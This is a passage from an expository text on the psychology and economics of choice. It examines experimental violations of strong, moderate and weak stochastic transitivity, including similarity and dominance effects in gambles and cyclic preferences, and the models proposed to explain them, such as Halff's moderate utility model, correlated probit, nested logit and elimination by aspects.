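A dislike of risk can't explain the result, because it would make the high-risk gamble do worse against both sure amounts. The figures suggest that people noticed a one-cent difference when the gamble's outcomes stayed near the sure amount, but mostly missed it when the outcomes varied by half a dollar. Busemeyer and James Townsend later attributed violations of this kind, like failures of the strong rule, to some pairs being easier to compare than others.

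Female túngara frogs show the same pattern when they choose mates by the sound of the males' calls. Lea and Ryan published hundreds of these choices in 2015, and He and Natenzon report the results for three calls, A, B and C, which differ in speed and in a measure of static attractiveness. The females chose B over A in 63 percent of trials and A over C in 84 percent. Under strong stochastic transitivity, they should have chosen B over C in at least 84 percent of trials, but they did so in only 69 percent.

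Frogs presumably don't try to look consistent to an experimenter or to make choices they can justify, so the cause of these violations need not involve deliberate reasoning. But the frogs are weaker evidence about similarity. The similarity effect would explain the percentages if A and C were the easiest calls to compare, but the percentages alone don't establish that. The females may also have differed in which calls they preferred.

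In the three triples below, a, b and c stand for the options in the order the strong rule uses.

| | a over b | b over c | Minimum for a over c under the strong rule | Bradley–Terry prediction from the first two shares | Observed a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Gambles (converted ratings) | 59% | 72% | 72% | 79% | 51% |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 84% | 90% | 69% |

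For the rectangles and the gambles, the similar pair has the share that is too large, as the similarity effect predicts. The gaps are also larger than sampling error would likely produce in a moderately large experiment. With 100 choices per pair, for example, the shortfall would be about three standard errors for the rectangles and about two and a half for the frogs. However, researchers chose to print these examples because they show the effect well.

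### Mellers and Biagini's reanalysis

The wider claim rests on 1994 work by Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini. They reviewed the earlier experiments and argued that whether violations of the strong rule occur depends on how comparable the options are. When two options have similar values on one attribute, people give more weight to the differences on the others. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of two jobs, where commuting time becomes more important if the salaries are about the same.

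We can use the argument to predict which triples should break the rule and which pair in each should have too large a share. Mellers and Biagini reanalysed several data sets to test this prediction and, according to Rieskamp and colleagues, found strong evidence for it.

Some caution is warranted because Mellers co-authored the 1992 experiments, the reanalysis and the review that calls its evidence strong. The 1992 gambles also can't serve as a fresh test of a pattern that she and her colleagues had already noticed in them. But the idea wasn't made up to fit those gambles, since Tversky and Russo had suggested in 1969 that similarity on one dimension might sharpen discrimination on another.

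Shubatt and Yang (2024) provide more recent support in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*. They assume that two options are easier to compare when they share more features, for a given difference in value, and when they are closer to dominance. From this they derive measures of how hard it is to compare options with several attributes, lotteries, and earlier and later rewards. In experiments where people chose between two options, these measures predict how often people make mistakes and how often they choose inconsistently. Because this test doesn't count violated triples, the sampling problem that makes the classic rates hard to interpret doesn't arise in the same way.

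## Experiments on dominance: when one option is better in every respect

Two dissimilar options can be easy to compare if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A chooser who sees this has no tradeoffs to weigh. Shubatt and Yang argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) that similarity reduces tradeoffs, whereas dominance removes them.

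Suppose somebody judges options on two attributes and gives them positive weights w₁ and w₂. If d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which a is ahead of b on each attribute, a's overall advantage is

w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂.

When a dominates b, neither amount is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is positive whatever the weights and however small the amounts. When a is better on one attribute and worse on the other, the sign of the total depends on the weights, and a person who is unsure of them may choose differently on different days. For example, a 75 percent chance of $21 dominates a 70 percent chance of $20. A 75 percent chance of $19 is about as close to the $20 gamble but doesn't dominate it, so the chooser has to decide whether the extra five points of probability are worth a dollar.

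As in Savage's story of the pony and the bicycles, a tiny advantage can make the choice between two options nearly certain, while the choice between the better one and a third option stays hard. This violates strong stochastic transitivity.

### Gambles tuned to each person

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, adjusted a pair of gambles for each of 22 male students at Caltech to create the tie that Savage had assumed. The low-risk gamble, l, was a 70 percent chance of about $20, and the high-risk gamble, h, was a 30 percent chance of a larger prize. They varied the larger prize between $30 and $80 across 160 choices to estimate the amount at which each student would pick l and h equally often. They dropped one student whose choices were too erratic for an estimate.

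In the main part of the experiment, each student saw slightly altered versions of l and h together with a third gamble for eight seconds. One of the three then disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the other two. The students knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Soltani and colleagues wanted to know whether the third gamble influenced the choice between l and h after it disappeared, so they discarded the trials in which l or h disappeared instead. Students could choose the third gamble only in those discarded trials, and He and Natenzon report the results for two kinds of third gamble. One kind, l+, dominated l, and the other, l−, was dominated by l. Neither kind dominated h or was dominated by it.

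| Opponent | Students chose l over it | Students chose h over it |
|---|---|---|
| l+ (dominates l) | 5% | 22% |
| l− (dominated by l) | 96% | 67% |

If l and h tie, these shares give two triples to check:

- l+ beats l 95 percent of the time, and l ties with h. The strong rule requires l+ to beat h at least 95 percent of the time, and the moderate rule requires more than 50 percent. The observed share is 78 percent.
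- h ties with l, and l beats l− 96 percent of the time. The strong rule requires h to beat l− at least 96 percent of the time, and the moderate rule again requires more than 50 percent. The observed share is 67 percent.

Both triples break the strong rule and satisfy the moderate one.

The tie between l and h was only approximate, since most of the students did not split their choices evenly. The conclusion about the strong rule doesn't depend on the tie. Students chose h over l+ more often than they chose l over l+, but they chose l over l− more often than they chose h over l−. The substitution form of the rule forbids such a reversal, however often students chose l over h. The conclusion about the moderate rule depends somewhat on the tie, but the rule holds as long as the students chose l over h between 33 and 78 percent of the time.

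There are two reasons for caution. First, the students had looked at three gambles before choosing between two, and Soltani and colleagues found that a gamble that later disappears can still shift the choice. The shifts they measured were small, though, averaging 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1 for dominating and dominated gambles, so such shifts probably can't account for shortfalls of 17 and 29 percentage points. Second, the shares combine the choices of 21 people. A student who leaned towards l would presumably choose l+ over h more readily than one who leaned towards h, and such differences could produce part of the pattern.

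### When people choose the worse gamble

The Caltech students took the dominant gamble about 19 times in 20. Other people take it less often, even when the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, asked 220 undergraduates to choose between gambles on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue marbles. A table showed what each gamble paid for each colour. In four of the choices, one gamble paid at least as much as the other for every colour.

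Each student answered these four questions twice, which allowed Birnbaum to separate slips from real preferences. Given a choice between a sure $8 and a gamble paying $10, $9 or $8, students chose the sure $8 in a quarter of their answers. If these had all been random slips, about 14 students would have chosen the sure $8 both times, but 34 did. Assuming that preferences stayed the same between the two answers and that slips were equally likely in either direction, Birnbaum estimated that 18 percent of the students really preferred the dominated option.

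| Dominant gamble | Dominated gamble | Answers that broke dominance | Estimated real preference for the dominated gamble | Same estimate, 89 students who favoured sure amounts | Same estimate, other 131 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 25% | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 19% | 12% | 28% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 10% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 9% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

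Most of the violations came from 89 students who usually took the sure amount in other choices, where neither gamble dominated. Birnbaum suspects that these students looked for the safer gamble and took it without comparing the prizes. The experiment may have encouraged this habit, because all the other choices were also between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The habit led to far fewer violations when the safer gamble was also the better one, as in the last two rows of the table.

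Some people choose the dominated gamble very consistently. In an earlier experiment, Birnbaum gave 22 people 60 tests of dominance each. Five of them chose the dominated gamble more than half the time, and two chose it all 60 times, although their answers to other questions were almost perfectly consistent and transitive.

Dominance doesn't make the choice easier for someone who never compares the prizes. It also matters less in group data when many people miss it. If a group picks the dominant gamble over the dominated one only 75 percent of the time, and a third option ties with the dominated one, strong stochastic transitivity requires the group to pick the dominant gamble over the third option at least 75 percent of the time, so 78 percent would satisfy it.

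### Dominance that is hard to see

With some gambles, most people choose the dominated one. Consider these two:

- G+: a 90 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 5 percent chance of $12
- G−: an 85 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $90 and a 10 percent chance of $12

G+ is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. For every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that much or more, and for some amounts it gives a higher chance. To confirm this, it is enough to check four amounts.

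| Chance of winning at least | G+ | G− |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | 90% | 85% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $12 | 100% | 100% |

G+ is never behind, and it is ahead at $96 and at $14. Its average payout is $87.70, compared with $87.30 for G−.

In a 1998 experiment that used G+ and G− and similar pairs, about 70 percent of undergraduates chose the dominated gamble. In a later experiment, about half of the people with doctorates did so. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, repeated the test with 100 people, who each made the same set of 40 choices several times. The test used G+ and G− and a second pair built in the same way. On the first pass, people chose the dominated gamble 64 percent of the time.

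The same people also saw the gambles with some of the outcomes split into separate lines:

| | 85% chance | 5% chance | 5% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G− | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

The gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes as before, but G+ now pays at least as much in every column. On the first pass, people chose the dominated gamble in this version only about 5 percent of the time. The difference between the versions must come from the presentation. Birnbaum and colleagues explain it by the weight people give to each listed outcome. In the original version, G− is listed with two large prizes and one small one, and G+ with one large prize and two small ones, which makes G− look better than it is.

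Practice also helped. By the last pass, the violation rate for the original version had fallen from 64 to 47 percent, although nobody had told the participants about dominance. In the split version it rose to about 11 percent, which Birnbaum and colleagues attributed to random error. Knowing that one gamble dominates another is therefore little help in predicting how often people will choose it, unless we also know whether they notice the dominance.

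This matters for transitivity because people may notice dominance in some pairs of a triple and miss it in others. Birnbaum and colleagues included a third gamble, G0, with a 90 percent chance of $96 and a 10 percent chance of $12. G+ dominates G0, and G0 dominates G−. On the last pass, people chose G+ over G0 79 percent of the time and G0 over G− 58.5 percent of the time, averaged over both sets of gambles. The strong rule requires them to choose G+ over G− at least 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 53.5 percent of the time. That is also below the 58.5 percent that the moderate rule requires, but sampling error could easily produce a gap that small.

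On the first pass, the majorities ranked the worst gamble first. People chose G− over G+ 63.5 percent of the time and G+ over G0 68 percent of the time, so the strong rule requires them to choose G− over G0 at least 68 percent of the time, but they did so only 60.5 percent of the time. This shortfall is smaller, and with 200 answers per pair, it would not be very surprising even if the true probabilities obeyed the rule.

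The unexpectedly large share on the last pass was for G+ over G0. Dominance is easiest to spot in this pair, because G+ differs from G0 only in that half of the chance of $12 has become a chance of $14. But that large share doesn't show that any individual broke the rule. Birnbaum and colleagues estimate that by the last pass 56 percent of the participants preferred the dominant gamble in all three pairs, while another 31 percent preferred G− to G+ and G+ to G0. Both groups have a consistent order in which G+ ranks above G0, and they differ only in where they place G−. Mixing them gives a very large share for G+ over G0 and much smaller shares for the other two pairs, which roughly matches the data.

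### Is it dominance, or only closeness?

In the Caltech experiment, l+ dominated l and l dominated l−, but both l+ and l− also resembled l. We therefore can't tell how much of the 95 and 96 percent shares came from dominance and how much from similarity. Soltani and colleagues also included gambles that were close to l but better on one dimension and worse on the other. Choices between these and l could have helped to separate the two explanations, but Soltani and colleagues discarded those trials, and He and Natenzon give shares only for l+ and l−.

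In gambles that Mellers and colleagues used in 1992, similarity was accompanied by violations of the strong rule even though no option dominated another. It is less clear whether dominance has the same effect between very different options. Birnbaum's students made fewer mistakes when the dominated gamble was far from the dominant one, as with $4, $4 and $2 against a sure $8. But that dominated gamble was also worth much less on average, which would make the choice easier anyway.

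Even a large difference in value doesn't reliably stop people from choosing a dominated gamble if the dominance is hidden. Birnbaum and colleagues built a more extreme version of G+ and G−, in which the dominated gamble was worth about $16 less on average. On the first pass, 39 percent of the answers still favoured it. Dominance may also be harder to see when the gambles are very similar. Soltani and colleagues found that the vanishing third gamble had no significant effect on the choice between l and h when it was very close to one of them, but had a strong effect when it was further away. They suggest that people can hardly distinguish a very close dominated gamble from the one that dominates it.

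In *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making* (1999), Adele Diederich and Jerome Busemeyer came closer to isolating what makes dominance effective by varying the correlation between the payoffs of two actions. Nobody chose the dominated action when both actions tended to pay well or badly at the same time (positive correlation), but people often chose it when one tended to pay well while the other paid badly (negative correlation). This result contradicts any model in which an action's value depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities, so it counts against giving each action a single score. It also shows that dominance alone doesn't guarantee an easy choice.

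However, the correlation between two options' payoffs is not the same as the distance between the options. To separate dominance from closeness, an experiment would need close and distant pairs, both with and without dominance, all with the same difference in value. It would also need to pair each option with a common third option, to test whether the choice shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. None of these experiments has that design.

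## How well the weak and moderate rules survive

Choices that break the strong rule may still obey the weak or the moderate one. In a 1992 passage that He and Natenzon quote, Mellers and colleagues wrote that violations of the strong rule were frequent, but that the two weaker rules were "often satisfied, although a few exceptions have been noted".

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) listed seven preference experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s that had tested the weak rule without finding a significant violation. In one of them, Griswold and Luce's study of gambles for cigarettes, many triples broke the strong rule. Tversky didn't find the weak rule's record very reassuring, because most of the experiments offered many options a few times each, with no theory of where a cycle might appear. He thought a better test would offer a few well-chosen options many times.

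### Gambles that differ in small steps

Tversky chose his options with a particular decision rule in mind. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Three applicants apply, each 2 points brighter and a year less experienced than the one before. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, because the third's IQ is 4 points higher.

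Tversky's five gambles, a to e, had the same structure. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average payout rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as shaded sectors of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 easy to ignore.

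Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize when two gambles were one step apart but preferred gamble e to gamble a. Over the next five weeks, each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated the weak rule, all in the predicted direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them.

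The choices of his third participant show how the cycle arises:

| Steps between the gambles | How often the participant took the larger prize |
|---|---|
| One (a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e) | 75%, 80%, 95%, 100% |
| Two (a–c, b–d, c–e) | 70%, 65%, 80% |
| Three (a–d, b–e) | 60%, 40% |
| Four (a–e) | 25% |

Given the shares in the first row, the strong rule would require a to beat e every time. Instead, the larger prize lost its appeal as the differences in the chance of winning added up. Another participant described this way of choosing almost exactly in an interview. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

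The result depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the selection test, and 13 passed with the original gambles. Only six passed when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and also adjusted the applicants' scores to match the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples formed cycles. He calculated that if the students had obeyed the weak rule, random variation would have produced cycles in about 20 percent.

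Because of the screening, these experiments don't measure how common cycles are. Tversky acknowledged this, saying he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and under what conditions.

### Cycles from changing preferences

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a failure of the weak rule need not mean that anyone has intransitive preferences. In their example, a student meets his advisor three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni center, the business library and the coffee shop. She chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time.

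The cycle arises because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. On Mondays her order is alumni center, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni center, library. Each day's order is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices from all three days.

Conversely, choices can obey the weak rule and still be impossible for somebody like her. A second advisor chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. If he ranked the three places at every meeting, even in a different order each time, he would hold both of the first two preferences at least 80 percent of the time. He would then have to choose the alumni center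 over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, rather than 70.

Regenwetter and colleagues checked whether Tversky's participants could have chosen like the first advisor, with an order that changed but was always consistent. They could rule this out with statistical confidence only for the third participant. He always chose d over e, so if his order was always consistent, he must have ranked a above e whenever he ranked a above d. He would then have chosen a over e at least as often as a over d, but he chose a over d 60 percent of the time and a over e only 25 percent of the time.

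They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a new set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a new set with prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. In both cash sets, one student's choices differed significantly from what would be expected if the student's ranking of the gambles could change between choices but was always transitive. No student's choices did so in the non-cash set.

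Researchers also dispute whether Tversky's participants broke the weak rule at all. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne argued in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. With the test they considered correct, they found only one of his violations significant. In 2005 Jay Myung and colleagues compared several models of the same data by another method, and their results supported Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that none of those models allowed for preference orders that change.

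The advisor's choices break the weak rule, so the example doesn't support that rule, though it is a good defence of transitive preferences. However sensible her reasons, no model that gives each meeting place one fixed score can reproduce her choices.

### Lotteries designed to cycle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built their options around a mathematical curiosity. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

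- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than lottery Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chose the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna designed ten triples of lotteries to test for such cycles and added an eleventh as a control. They had 100 students at the University of Warwick make every choice twice, and each student played one of their chosen lotteries for money.

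In the triple above, 59 percent of the students' answers formed a cycle, compared with 6 percent in the control triple. The average over the ten designed triples was 26.5 percent, which means little by itself because a student who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the 26 students who gave the same cycle on both occasions in the triple above. They preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the reverse of the cycle that had inspired the design.

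Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, pointed out that choice shares pooled over many students can mislead about whether individual students choose consistently. The shares can form a cycle even when every student has a consistent order, just as the advisor's three days do. They can also satisfy even the strong rule when two thirds of the students choose in cycles, if half of those cycles run in each direction and cancel out.

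Birnbaum used the repeated choices to separate slips from stable preferences, and found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the eleven triples. The pooled majorities also form a cycle in each of the three:

| X (two equal prizes and a smaller one) | Y | Z (one large prize and two small ones) | Y over X | Z over Y | X over Z | Estimated share of students with this cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
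| £15, £15, £3 | £10 | £27, £5, £5 | 71.5% | 64.5% | 73% | 51% |
| £9, £9, £3 | £6 | £16, £4, £4 | 57.5% | 68% | 60% | 34% |
| £14, £14, £2 | £8 | £21, £6, £6 | 67.5% | 76.5% | 53.5% | 38% |

Birnbaum estimated that, on average over all eleven triples, 18 percent of the students had this cycle, more than in earlier studies of similar choices. The 51 percent estimate is the least secure of the three, because Birnbaum's model fits that triple poorly and the other two well. The model assumes that preferences stay the same, but the students ranked all three lotteries of each triple between the two rounds, and afterwards fewer of them showed this cycle and more showed the opposite one.

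Butler and Pogrebna used the rankings to test whether changing but consistent orders could explain the cycles. Anyone who ranks Y, the sure £10, first of the three must also rank it above Z, so if the same mixture of orders governed both tasks, students would choose Y over Z at least as often as they ranked it first. But they ranked it first 48.5 percent of the time, after choosing it over Z in only 35.5 percent of the paired choices, so the same mixture can't explain both tasks. The rankings still can't establish that preferences over pairs were cyclic, because the presence of the third lottery may have changed how students compared the other two, as Butler and Pogrebna also believe.

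### Cycles made of quick choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to separate real cycles from noise using how long people took to choose. People usually decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes. If noise caused the cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice.

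A reanalysis covered two experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which each person made the same choices between lotteries many times. On average, participants broke the weak rule in 21 percent of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15 percent in the second. These figures describe individuals, so differences in taste between people can't explain them. In the first experiment, 54 percent of the violations consisted entirely of choices that were quick for the person making them. In the second, 90 percent did.

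Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also develop a stricter test for cyclic preferences. They say no model with consistent preferences and noise can explain the choices that the test classifies as cyclic. That claim assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If the advisor took equally long over every choice, for example, the test would classify her preferences as cyclic, even though she has a consistent order each day.

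The most common cycles again involved small steps. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants cycled in the opposite direction because they chose the larger prize at each small step. Cycles therefore seem to depend more on small steps than on which attribute people neglect.

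### What the moderate rule adds

The moderate rule is much stricter than the weak rule, especially when there are more options. With three options, it allows two thirds of the rankings of choice probabilities that the weak rule allows. With four options it allows fewer than a quarter, and with five, fewer than one in seventeen. A proof by He and Natenzon shows that this fraction approaches zero as the number of options grows.

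These fractions treat every ranking as equally likely, although real choices don't produce all rankings equally often. They still show how restrictive the moderate rule is, and therefore how much a model that assumes it can predict about pairs nobody has compared yet.

The moderate rule also rules out choices like those of the second advisor. With up to five options, choices can come from changing but consistent orders if, for any three options taken in any order,

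P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

For the second advisor the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. The moderate rule prevents a sum above 1, because it makes P(a,c) at least the smaller of the first two probabilities, so subtracting P(a,c) leaves at most the larger one. The first advisor satisfies the inequality but breaks the moderate rule, so the inequality does not imply the rule.

Along a chain of small steps, the moderate rule fails before the weak one does. Tversky's third participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time and b over c 80 percent of the time, but a over c only 70 percent of the time. The majorities are consistent, so the weak rule holds, but the moderate rule requires the last share to be at least 75 percent. Of the ten triples in this participant's data, four form cycles and the other six break the moderate rule. With 20 choices per pair, sampling error could explain some of these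 shortfalls, but probably not the steady fall in the shares as the gambles get further apart.

### Which options break the weak rule

Similarity and dominance usually break the strong rule by making one comparison unusually easy. In the experiments with rectangles, the Caltech students' gambles and the frog calls, this raised one share without reversing any majority, and all the published examples from these experiments satisfy the moderate rule. However, the triple that Rieskamp and colleagues chose from the gambles of Mellers and colleagues breaks the moderate rule. It satisfies the weak rule by only one percentage point, far less than the sampling error.

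The clearest failures of the weak rule come from trade-offs in which people weigh small and large differences differently. Tversky considered a person who compares options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, this person's majority choices are consistent over the whole range of possible options only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. The strong rule then holds too, so any failure of the strong rule means that this person's majority choices form a cycle somewhere, although it may take specially designed options to find it. With only two attributes, the weak rule can hold everywhere while the strong rule fails.

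The weak rule is therefore a fair approximation when a few options differ mainly in how easy they are to compare. It is less safe for a long series of small trade-offs. The failure rates for such series come from lotteries that researchers designed or chose to study cycles, so everyday rates may be much lower. But Tversky thought such cycles also occur outside the laboratory. He imagined a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. When the total reaches $2,593, he realises he would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for all the extras.

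## Models in which the difficulty of a comparison depends on the pair

The simplest way to let some comparisons be harder than others is to keep one value for each option and add a second number for each pair. Henry Halff proposed a formula of this kind in 1976:

P(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b) ).

Here u(a) is the value of option a, which is the same whichever option a is compared with. The increasing function F converts the ratio into a probability. It satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x), so options of equal value each win half the time. The logistic and normal cumulative distribution functions both meet these conditions.

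The formula adds d(a,b), the distance between the two options. This distance is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from a to c is never longer than the route through b. For a given gap in value, a longer distance moves the probability closer to 1/2. If all pairs are equally far apart, the formula reduces to a score-difference model, which is Bradley–Terry when F is logistic. Psychologists and economists call the general version the moderate utility model.

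Tversky and Russo's rectangles illustrate the formula. If value is area, the largest rectangle has the same advantage over each of the other two. The inmates correctly chose it over the similar rectangle 85 percent of the time and over the dissimilar one 67 percent of the time. With a normal F, these rates correspond to ratios of 1.04 and 0.44. Since the advantage is the same, the dissimilar rectangle must be about 2.4 times as far from the largest as the similar one is, which means that the inmates' impression of the difference in area was about 2.4 times as noisy for the dissimilar pair.

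### From the triangle inequality to the moderate rule

Suppose a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, so neither gap in value is negative. Let r₁ be the ratio for a and b, r₂ the ratio for b and c, and m the smaller ratio.

1. The gaps add up, so u(a) − u(c) = r₁ × d(a,b) + r₂ × d(b,c).
2. Replacing both ratios with m can only lower the total, so u(a) − u(c) ≥ m × (d(a,b) + d(b,c)).
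3. By the triangle inequality, the route through b is at least as long as d(a,c), so u(a) − u(c) ≥ m × d(a,c).

Dividing by d(a,c) shows that the ratio for a and c is at least m. Since F is increasing, P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), which is the moderate rule. The ratio equals m only if r₁ = r₂, which gives the strict clause.

In 2024, He and Natenzon proved the converse, that whenever choice probabilities for a finite set of options obey the moderate rule with its strict clause, there are values, distances and a function F that reproduce them. Carroll and De Soete's 1991 paper, *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, had credited Halff with both directions, but He and Natenzon credit him only with proving that the formula implies the "at least" form of the rule.

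Their proof ranks the options by majority choice and uses each option's rank as its value. It then places the options almost in a straight line, with pairs slightly closer together when their choice probabilities are more extreme. On a straight line, the route from a to c through b is exactly as long as the direct one, so even a small adjustment could violate the triangle inequality, but the moderate rule ensures that it doesn't.

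In the running example, P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8. If a, b and c have values 2, 1 and 0, and F(x) = 1/2 + x, the distance from a to b must be 10 and the distance from b to c about 3.3, so the route from a to c through b has length 13.3. If P(a,c) is 0.7, the distance from a to c is 10, which satisfies the triangle inequality because it is shorter than the route through b. If P(a,c) is 0.55, the distance must be 40, about three times as long as that route, which violates the inequality. By Halff's argument, no other values or choice of F would prevent this violation.

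Without the triangle inequality, a distance of 40 would be acceptable, because we could divide any pair's gap in value by whatever ratio fits the data and call the result a distance. He and Natenzon prove that the formula then fits all choices that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and no others.

Even with the triangle inequality, the formula is very flexible. It has an adjustable value for every option and an adjustable distance for every pair, which together outnumber the choice probabilities. Without a theory of what determines the distances, it predicts nothing about an untested pair beyond what the moderate rule requires.

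### Distance as noise

Like one derivation of Bradley–Terry, the correlated probit model assumes that values fluctuate and that the chooser takes whichever option is worth more at the moment. But the fluctuations follow a joint normal distribution and need not be independent. The probability of choosing a is then the normal curve evaluated at

(average value of a − average value of b) / (standard deviation of the difference).

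This is Halff's formula with the standard deviation as the distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. If the fluctuations are independent and equally large, the standard deviation is the same for every pair and strong stochastic transitivity holds again. If two options tend to rise and fall together, most of the fluctuation cancels out when the chooser compares them. For the rectangles, if all errors have the same variance and errors about dissimilar shapes are uncorrelated, the errors about the similar pair must have a correlation of about 0.82.

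Busemeyer and Townsend used the same ratio to explain the choices between gambles and sure amounts that Rieskamp and colleagues report. The average gap in value was 1 cent, and the standard deviations were 5 and 50 cents. If we put these numbers straight into the formula, the predictions have the right order but lie too close to 50 percent. They improve if people behaved as though both standard deviations were a third as large, as they would if they averaged nine imagined plays of each gamble:

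| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamble over a sure loss of 1 cent | 73% | 75% |
| High-risk gamble over a sure loss of 1 cent | 52% | 56% |
| Low-risk gamble over a sure gain of 1 cent | 27% | 30% |
| High-risk gamble over a sure gain of 1 cent | 48% | 50% |

The factor of three comes from looking at the data, but this single number brings all four predictions within four percentage points of the observed values.

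Carroll and De Soete offer a reason why similar options should have correlated values. In their wandering vector model, each option is a point in a space of attributes, and the chooser values it by adding up its attributes with weights that vary from one choice to the next. This variation affects a comparison only through the attributes on which the options differ. How much the traveller likes Paris today doesn't affect a choice between two trips to Paris. If the weights have independent normal distributions with equal variance, the standard deviation of the difference in value is proportional to the straight-line distance between the two points.

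Carroll and De Soete also fitted a related model to Rumelhart and Greeno's celebrity data, which came from 234 undergraduates. In this model, each chooser has an ideal point, which moves from choice to choice, and picks the celebrity closer to it. A two-dimensional version fitted best among the spatial models they tried, while Thurstone's model with equal, independent noise fitted poorly. The fitted map put the politicians, the film stars and the athletes in three separate quadrants, although the model was fitted only to choice shares, without information about who resembled whom. This is some evidence that the distances capture similarity. But the shares pool all the students, so the map may partly reflect differences in taste between them.

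The nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, is cruder. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. Within a nest, the probability is

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))/λ)),

and between nests λ is replaced by 1. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony have equal values, the bell adds 0.1, and λ is 0.02 for bicycles. The bicycle with the bell then beats the plain one 99.3 percent of the time but the pony only 52.5 percent of the time.

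Choices within a nest still follow Bradley–Terry, so the model can't explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity among three bicycles in the same nest. Rieskamp and colleagues also object that the choice of nests is rather ad hoc and does little to explain why similarity matters. If the analyst can't tell in advance which nest a new option belongs to, the model makes no prediction about it.

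### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) describes a choice procedure rather than a source of noise. Each option has a set of aspects, such as being in Paris or including a cash bonus, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option remains.

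With two options, an aspect that both share eliminates neither, so only the unshared aspects matter:

P(a,b) = (weight of aspects only a has) / (weight of aspects only a has + weight of aspects only b has).

Suppose Paris and Rome each have a weight of 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.05. The two trips to Paris differ only in the bonus, so the traveller always takes the one that includes it. When the choice is between the improved trip and Rome, the unshared aspects have total weights of 1.05 and 1, so the traveller takes the improved trip with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51 percent, whereas strong stochastic transitivity would require 100 percent.

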